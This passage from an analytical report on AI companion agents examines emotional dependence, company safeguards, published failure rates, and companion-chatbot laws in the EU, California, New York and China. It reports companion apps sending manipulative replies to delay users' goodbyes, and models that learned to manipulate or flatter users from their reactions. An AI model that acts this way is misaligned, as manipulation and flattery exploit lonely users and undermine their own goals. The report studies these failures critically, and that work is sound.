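A better reply would be, "Goodnight. You wanted to be asleep by now, but I can talk if tonight is hard. Maybe call your brother tomorrow?" This reply uses the same estimate of Daniel's loneliness, but it leaves the choice to him and reminds him of his own goals. It could still become a problem if the offer to talk kept him up every night. If he had asked the agent to distract him on bad nights, a question about his brother could be what he wanted, as long as the agent did not pretend to have been thinking about it all day.

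### Whether business models matter more than design

Some people would say these distinctions matter little in practice, because companies will build whatever earns them money and will soon drop a careful intervention policy if it reduces revenue. Many companion apps sell adverts, subscriptions or extra features, all of which bring in more money when people stay longer. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it increases engagement. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them.

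The farewell audit offers some support for a link between revenue and manipulation. Flourish, the only app that sold no premium features, was also the only one with no manipulative replies. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. But Flourish also differs in design, since it presents itself as a wellness app and offers a single companion. Among the other five apps, the three with adverts include the two with the highest rates of manipulative replies and the one with the lowest. That one, Chai, had less than half the rate of Replika, which has no adverts. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of revenue from the effect of design.

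The training experiments are a stronger objection, because neither Williams and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had anything to sell, yet their models learned to manipulate or flatter just from users' reactions. A charity that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could have the same problem. In the loneliness simulation described earlier, the choice of reward alone also produced harm. Changing who pays may not remove the problem either, as in the earlier story of a companion provided by an employer.

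Business models probably matter most after someone has found a problem. In the farewell experiment, removing the "one more thing" message would have reduced use by about 80 seconds per goodbye, and keeping it did not make people more likely to say they would leave the app. A company that earns money from that extra time has a reason to keep the message, even though a plain goodbye is easy to write.

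## Safeguards in products and in law

A company that profits from long conversations can still choose to limit them, and some laws now require it to. Nearly all the safeguards in use apply to general chatbots and companion apps, while those designed for needs-based agents are mostly proposals.

### What companies say they do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI revised it to state explicitly that a model should support users' real-world relationships, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), a report on the company's tests of that model, adds that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model should also refuse romantic role-play and avoid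 presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Claude may support someone who relies on it emotionally, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

OpenAI has also changed the product around the model. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, offers crisis hotlines, moves some sensitive conversations to models that OpenAI considers safer, and gives parents tools to manage a teenager's use. OpenAI's 2025 announcement includes no figures on whether the break reminders shorten sessions.

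A company has to define unhealthy reliance before it can train a model to respond to it. OpenAI looks for signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. This question could help the user think about their friendships, but it also keeps the conversation going, which is a fault under MIT Media Lab's benchmark.

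### What the published failure rates measure

OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its policy on emotional reliance by about 80% in real conversations. In deliberately difficult test conversations, compliance with the policy rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones than with the older GPT-4o. On emotional reliance and two related topics, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the result depends partly on who grades the replies.

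OpenAI has since begun testing its models in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, correspond to these shares of replies that broke company policy:

| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
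| Other mental health | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Self-harm | 18.4% | 16.1% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The failure rate for self-harm tripled between the June and August models, a change OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI did not see more undesirable replies when it tried the August model with real users, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics.

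These percentages are per reply, so a longer conversation is more likely to contain a failure. At a failure rate of 3.9%, about a third of ten-reply conversations would contain one if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in the hardest conversations, which would lower that share. The tests are also much harder than ordinary use, so they don't measure how often users receive such replies.

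OpenAI warns that its tests, graders and comparison models change, so scores can be compared reliably only within the same system card. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, gives GPT-5.3 Instant a score of 92.4% for self-harm, but the August card gives it 81.6%.

A more basic limit is that OpenAI's test for emotional reliance checks only whether the model's output breaks the company's own policy on unhealthy attachment. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of OpenAI's mental-health scores in *GPT 5.5*. A model could follow the policy in every reply while a user gradually stopped seeing friends.

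This limitation matters more for OpenAI's newer products. In September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents that work proactively and follow up by text message, email and Slack. The system card reports tests of how dots handle malicious emails, changed permissions and misleading prompts, but no separate test of emotional reliance. People may relate differently to an agent that contacts them than to a chatbot they have to open.

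### Safeguards designed for needs-based agents

Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers remove features that encourage dependence, including sycophancy and unclear boundaries, and that the agent establish from the start whether it is an assistant or a companion. But they also recommend warmth and a sense of shared identity, which make people more willing to interact, though they warn against creating too much trust this way. In the relationship-seeking trial, a warmer manner increased attachment without improving emotional health, which suggests a further risk.

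**Correctable records.** Ding and colleagues want people to be able to inspect, correct, delete, pause, export and reset the agent's model of them. A correction has to apply to everything that affects the agent's behaviour. If a woman tells her agent that she was busy in March, not lonely, the agent should change its memory of March, its predictions and its rule for when to check on her. Current agents can fail at this. Users of Quan and colleagues' emotional support agent found that their corrections did not last.

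**Processing on the device.** In the design by Ding and colleagues, a person's own phone or computer holds the main copy of their memories, predictions and limits. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The device interprets the request using the personal record.
2. A "privacy gateway" decides whether the task needs a larger model in the cloud.
3. If it does, the device sends a summary without unnecessary personal details.
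4. The device checks the answer against the person's limits before acting on it or changing its memory.

For the man whose pills make him dizzy, the device could ask a cloud model about the drug's side effects without sending his name or mentioning his daughter. However, a list of drugs can reveal an illness, and Ding and colleagues accept that a summary may still identify a person. Someone can also steal the phone or read a shared tablet, and a small local model may give worse answers. Ding and colleagues propose comparing this design with cloud-only and device-only versions but report no results.

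An agent may need to infer that someone is lonely in order to suggest calling a friend, but it should not use that inference to time a subscription offer. Ding and colleagues propose separate memories for contexts such as family, health and work, limits on commercial nudges, and logs that an auditor can check. They also want changes of role to be explicit, so that a scheduling assistant cannot become a behavioural coach without the user knowing.

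OpenAI's tests of dots offer some indirect evidence on such limits. The agent responded correctly in all 17 cases where a user explicitly changed its permissions during a task. It did worse when it had to infer the boundaries between a series of related tasks. Graders flagged moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. These were work tasks, not emotional conversations, but the results suggest that a needs-based agent should not have to guess what it may do with an inference. Software outside the model could enforce a written limit.

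**Handover to people.** Ding and colleagues argue that the safe response in a crisis is often to bring in a person rather than try to improve the AI's side of the conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI describes sending conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who may contact the police if the threat is imminent. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

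An alert does not ensure that the person receives help. In the Swiss experiment on support prompts, people often felt that nobody was available. A fair test of handover would therefore measure how many people reached someone, how long it took and whether they wanted the contact. Microsoft Research's *Towards the Psychological Security of Agentic AI* gives no results but describes a planned project to develop ways for clinicians to probe such systems for harm, using a chatbot for people with early cognitive decline.

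**Planned endings.** One safeguard is advance notice of a change or closure. Another, proposed by Ding and colleagues, is to let people move their personal model to another device or provider so they don't have to start again. But an exported file containing years of someone's moods and relationships is easier to steal than scattered chat records. No trial described so far has tested whether notice or portability reduces grief.

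### What the laws require

Four sets of rules apply most directly to these designs. This table covers their main requirements as of late 2026:

| Rules | In force since | Detect | Disclose | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans: February 2025. Disclosure: August 2026 | No general duty to detect distress | That the user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious; any use of emotion recognition | Seriously harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability; most biometric emotion recognition at work and in education |
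| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | That the companion is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; reminders every three hours for known minors | Content that encourages suicide or self-harm; sexually explicit images for known minors |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | That the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours | No specific ban on encouraging dependence |
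| China's Interim Measures | July 2026 | Dependence, extreme emotion, threats to life, major financial loss, users who are minors | That the service is an AI; a reminder every two hours | Encouraging dependence, psychological manipulation, obstructing exit |

The EU AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so it could apply to manipulation that a model learned without anyone planning it, although the word "purposefully" makes this disputable. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not list loneliness. An app that delays someone's goodbye by a minute would probably not meet the standard of significant harm.

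The Act's limits on emotion recognition apply only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heartbeat. Employers and schools may not make such inferences except for medical or safety reasons. In the fictional case of Jonas, whose employer provides a mental-health companion, the ban would not cover software that checked his typed messages for distress, but software that checked his voice would need a medical or safety justification. The Act does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, so a watch that infers fatigue also falls outside the ban. In most other settings the Act classifies biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, but an amendment has postponed the resulting duties until December 2027.

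New York's definition of a companion closely matches the description of a needs-based agent. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. California also requires companies to publish their procedures and, from July 2027, to report annually how many referrals they made, without identifying users. Neither law directly requires companies to detect growing dependence.

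China's rules go furthest. Regulators began consulting on a draft in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and adopted the final version the following April. It applies to services that imitate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, shows how many of its provisions concern design:

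- Providers may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the interaction to hold them back.
- Providers must give notice before closing a service or, if they can't, announce the closure promptly.
- Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.

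The exit rule appears to ban the "one more thing" messages that kept people talking in the farewell experiment, whether or not they cause serious harm. The fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at about US$1,500 to US$30,000 where no other law sets a penalty. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a stronger threat.

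*价值嵌入与程序防御*, by Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, compares China's draft with the two state laws (Xin, 2026). In Xin's account, the American laws let people decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider relationships. But the Chinese approach also gives the state more say over those relationships. The same article of the draft that bans encouraging dependence also bans content contrary to "core socialist values".

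### Protecting people by monitoring them

A company can detect an explicit suicide plan from a single message, but it can't detect dependence from use alone, as the nurse and the student with the same reliance ratio showed. To tell such people apart, an agent needs private information about the rest of their lives. The agent, or anyone who obtained its records, could also use that information to exploit them.

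OpenAI's safety summaries are one attempt to limit this problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the summaries as short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A specially trained model writes the notes only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

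In difficult tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting scores, so readers can't tell how often the system still failed. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious with someone in later conversations, and the announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct one. The notes have a narrow purpose but lack user control by the standard of Ding and colleagues.

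The rarity of crises makes the conflict harder to resolve. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a group of one million users, that is 1,500 people. Suppose a sensitive detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while a strict detector finds 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%. With these invented accuracy rates, the results would be:

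| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk found | 1,350 | 900 |
| People at risk missed | 150 | 600 |
| Other people flagged | 9,985 | 499 |

Only about 12% of the people flagged by the sensitive detector are at risk. That many false alarms may be acceptable if ChatGPT responds by asking how they are, but not if OpenAI phones their relatives. An agent should therefore require stronger evidence for more intrusive actions. More information about each person could reduce both false alarms and missed cases, but this gives companies a safety reason to collect more private data.

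China's rules require both protection and monitoring. Providers must collect an emergency contact when users register, and call that person or a guardian if they find clear signs of danger to life. They must also encrypt conversations, let users copy and delete them, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information in them. Xinhua (2026) describes this as giving users full control over their personal data. This overstates their control, because the translated text mentions chat records but does not address inferences drawn from them. A user who deletes their conversations may not know whether the provider still classifies that user as dependent.

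Better protection could require still more monitoring. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), by two Chinese legal scholars, criticises the rules for using too narrow a standard to identify vulnerable people and proposes taking mental condition into account. A grieving 40-year-old may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old, but to identify such users a provider would have to ask about their mental health or infer it.

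Some safeguards avoid this trade-off because they don't require a company to estimate anyone's feelings. A company can let people leave when they say goodbye, stop rewarding its models for longer conversations, and announce closures in advance. It can also use timed reminders. China's two-hour reminder, for example, applies to every user, whether or not they seem dependent. These measures should come first, although timed reminders still need testing.

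Detection is easier to justify for immediate danger, where a missed case could be fatal. If detection ran on the user's device, the agent could offer a crisis line without sending the conversation to the company. The device could also report each referral without identifying the user, which is all California's annual count requires. Outsiders would find it harder to check for missed cases, so the company would still need to test detection with volunteers who agreed to share their conversations.

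Users can also agree in advance on when the agent may contact other people. A user could name a sister as a contact, allow the agent to call her if it finds a suicide plan, and forbid it to tell her about the user's loneliness or heavy use of the agent. The agent would still make mistakes, but the user would know what it might reveal and to whom.
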